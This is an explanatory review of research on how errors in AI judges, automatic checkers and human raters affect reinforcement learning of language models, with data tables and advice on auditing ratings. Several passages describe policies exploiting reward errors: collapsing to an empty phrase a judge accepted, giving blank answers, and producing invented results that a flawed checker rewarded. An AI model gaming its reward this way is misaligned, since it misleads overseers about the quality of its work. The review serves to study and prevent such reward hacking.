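An average error rate can't show that a reward is reliable enough for a model to be trained to maximise it. The rate applies to the mix of outputs in the audit, and training shifts that mix towards the outputs that raters accept most often, whether or not they are correct.

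### Evidence that training tolerates poor judges

In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) compared cheap and expensive AI judges as sources of reward. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical questions, and also trained the largest on legal and financial questions. The judge decided whether an answer met each criterion in the question's rubric. The researchers screened 52 judges and chose 12 to provide rewards in training. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 supplied reference verdicts for measuring the judges' accuracy, and also scored the trained models on separate questions.

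The table gives results for six of the judges on hard medical questions. The false positive rates are approximate, calculated from the reported accuracy, precision and recall. They apply to single criteria, not whole answers.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with references | True positive rate | False positive rate | Lead (*s* − *f*) | Score, 8B model | Score, 1.7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
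| Gemma 4 31B | 85% | 87% | 17% | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| GPT oss 20B | 81% | 78% | 17% | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 79% | 78% | 20% | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 77% | 83% | 28% | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 65% | 77% | 44% | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 52% | 67% | 59% | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| No training | – | – | – | – | 0.16 | 0.08 |

Qwen3 Next 80B's verdicts differed from the references on 35% of criteria, but the larger model trained on those verdicts still improved from 0.16 to 0.29. Gemma 4 26B did as well as any judge in the table. It cost about $0.45 per 1,000 tasks, while Claude Opus 4.6 cost $133.20 under the more thorough procedure used for the references. These results are strong evidence that a judge can make many mistakes and still be useful.

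But training with Qwen3 8B made both models worse, even though its lead was nearly the same as Gemma 4 26B's. The researchers could not establish why. With LFM2 24B, whose verdicts were little better than chance, the larger model still improved, but the smaller one broke down, and its average answer shrank from 808 tokens to about one. The averages are enough to see that LFM2 24B was a poor choice, but not that Qwen3 8B was.

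A judge can agree with a stronger judge and still be wrong. In a sample of 454 criteria, the three reference models all agreed on only 81.5%. Two human experts checked 50 of Claude's verdicts and found no errors, but a sample that small is consistent with an error rate of up to about 6%. The same reference models scored the trained models, so a model that learned to exploit a weakness shared by the training judge and the reference models would appear to have improved.

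The legal and financial answers also grew from about 2,000 tokens to nearly the 5,000-token limit, and the researchers could not tell whether the extra text was useful. They did not repeat the training runs under controlled conditions or run a dedicated test for exploitable errors.

In an earlier paper, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, three of the same researchers (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) controlled the errors directly. They trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and sometimes reversed the test results for a whole group of attempts. With 20% of groups reversed, the model's scores late in training averaged within one point of those from training without reversals, though the 95% confidence interval extends to a loss of 2.9 points. A reversed group pushes the model in the opposite direction, so out of every 100 groups, the 20 reversed ones cancel 20 of the 80 correct ones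 and leave 60% of the signal.

Reversing the ratings of 10% of individual attempts did more damage, lowering the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, because it can scramble the ranking within a group. In all these tests, the errors changed at random each time a problem came up, so the policy had no fixed weakness to learn. When a small language model was the judge instead, the rewards it gave kept rising while the policy's true score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652. The policy seems to have exploited the judge's errors, but the experiment doesn't prove it.

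### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of imperfect automatic checkers and conclude that the kind of mistake a checker makes affects training more than how often it makes one. Random mistakes usually just slow the policy's learning. Systematic false positives can stall or ruin training if the policy learns to produce the outputs the checker wrongly accepts.

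Even random errors can do harm. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72% on a mathematics benchmark when the researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, compared with 76% without errors. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when they reversed the rewards for 30%.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compares random and systematic errors by training two models on sums with decimals and adding chosen errors to an otherwise perfect checker. Moderate random errors delayed learning but had little effect on the final result. Systematic false negatives also caused only a delay, even when the checker rejected every answer in English. In that case, one of the models learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

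Systematic false positives, where the checker accepted any output with a particular feature, did more harm. Gupta and Joshi report that 85.6% of answers were correct after training with a perfect checker, compared with 64.3% when the checker accepted any output with one such feature and 0.6% when it accepted any output with another.

The outcomes differed because each feature went with different behaviour. In the milder case, outputs with the feature mostly contained sound working, so the policy kept its arithmetic ability, but it stopped improving once the checker accepted almost everything. In the severe case, the feature went with invented results, and training reinforced both. Egashira and colleagues use the term "conditional advantage" for how much better or worse than average the outputs with a feature do on a perfect check. Collapse was most likely when the starting model already produced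 the feature fairly often and those outputs were worse than average. Rare features that went with bad work tended to disappear during training.

Another of their tests shows that a checker with fewer errors can do more harm. One checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the correct number, whether too high or too low. A stricter one accepted only those that were wrong in one direction. The stricter checker made fewer mistakes at the start but trained worse models, probably because it pushed them towards consistently high or consistently low answers.

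Policies have also exploited rating errors that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which about 94% of a policy's outputs became the same empty phrase, which an AI judge accepted. In another study, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly to blank answers. When a weak judge graded medical answers, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet rose from 39% to 65% during training. There was no such trend with a stronger judge.

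Xu and colleagues warn that when a developer rewards wrong outputs for passing a partial check, the policy shifts toward producing them. This did not happen in one study in the review. Faulty programming tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points, but accuracy on separate tests did not suffer, and false positives did not increase over 800 training steps. The policy apparently found no easy way to produce more of them.

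The human mistakes in this evidence are errors in answer keys. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 600 training questions from the database benchmark BIRD and corrected 372 of them (62%). Five models were 5% to 12% less accurate when trained on the original version than on the corrected one.

If the stored answer to a question is wrong, the same error affects every attempt the policy makes at that question. If the checker accepts only that answer, *s* is zero for the question, and the policy earns a reward only by giving the wrong answer. Training can therefore push the policy toward wrong answers on many questions even when the average lead across all questions is positive.

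Zhu and Kang also re-examined an earlier result in which a model trained only on wrong mathematics answers did almost as well as one trained on right ones. They found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. After they removed these, the model trained on wrong answers scored 9 points lower on the main benchmark than the one trained on right answers.

Gupta and Joshi point out that the studies reporting tolerance mostly used random errors, while Zhu and Kang's wrong answers followed the model's own mistakes. This difference explains much of the disagreement between the studies. But random errors lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points in one study with limited training and a penalty for diverging from the starting model, though other features of its design may explain part of the loss. The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 reviewed studies that trained a policy, 44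 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

### From automatic checkers to human raters

All these training experiments used automatic checks or AI judges. The mistakes in BIRD came from people writing answers, not rating a model's outputs. Gupta and Joshi largely leave out reward models trained on human preferences.

The results on random errors also apply to raters whose mistakes don't depend on an output's content. RLHF might handle such mistakes better than the experiments suggest, because a reward model fitted to many ratings averages them out. If the reward model can distinguish right outputs from wrong ones, it will give every right output about *s* and every wrong one about *f*, without the noise of individual ratings. Wu's experiment with swapped preference labels also used random errors. Errors from habits that raters share, such as trusting confident-sounding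 answers, don't average out in this way.

The results on exploitation carry over only if the reward model learns the raters' habit and the policy can produce outputs that exploit that habit. In Wen's study, raters accepted many more wrong answers after the policy was trained. Even with perfect raters, the risk would remain because the reward model can develop its own errors.

Unlike a fixed checker, human raters can learn to notice errors they used to miss. A rater who has come across several invented quotations may start looking quotations up. This helps the policy only if the developer collects new ratings and updates the reward model, because a reward model fitted once to old ratings doesn't change.

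Occasional checks by experts could limit the damage. When Egashira and colleagues used the perfect checker on one training step in ten, they mostly restored learning that would otherwise have stalled. They had to use it on every second step to prevent a collapse. In most cases, the policy kept producing the rewarded feature but learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. Having experts judge a tenth of all training outputs would be expensive, and the experts would also make mistakes.

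### What an audit should report

An audit of ratings for training should give the false positive rate for each kind of wrong answer and how often raters accept right answers. In the earlier example, the average false positive rate of 13% hides the fact that raters accept 75% of invented quotations and only 70% of right answers, so training could reward a model for inventing quotations.

The audit should also record how often each kind appears in the current model's outputs, so that a repeat audit can show which kinds are becoming more common. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, and tracking true correctness alongside the training reward.

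A random sample will probably contain too few wrong answers of a rare kind to show how often raters accept them. In the example, only about five of 100 wrong answers would be persuasive. A developer who notices that raters accepted most of those five can collect more. If raters accept 30 out of 40, the 95% confidence interval for the acceptance rate is 60% to 86%, which is high enough to show that persuasive wrong answers compete with right ones.

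Searching for the kind of wrong answer that raters accept most often also produces false alarms. Suppose an audit covers 20 kinds, with ten examples of each, and raters accept 13% of every kind in the long run. There is still a 47% chance that the audit will find an acceptance rate of 40% or more for at least one kind. The developer should therefore retest the worst-looking kinds on fresh examples before reporting their rates.

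Nobody can list every kind of wrong answer in advance, but specialists can check for mistakes in 100 of the outputs that the reward model scores highest and in 100 random ones. If they find clearly more mistakes among the high-scoring outputs, the reward already favours some kind of error, even if nobody has identified it yet.
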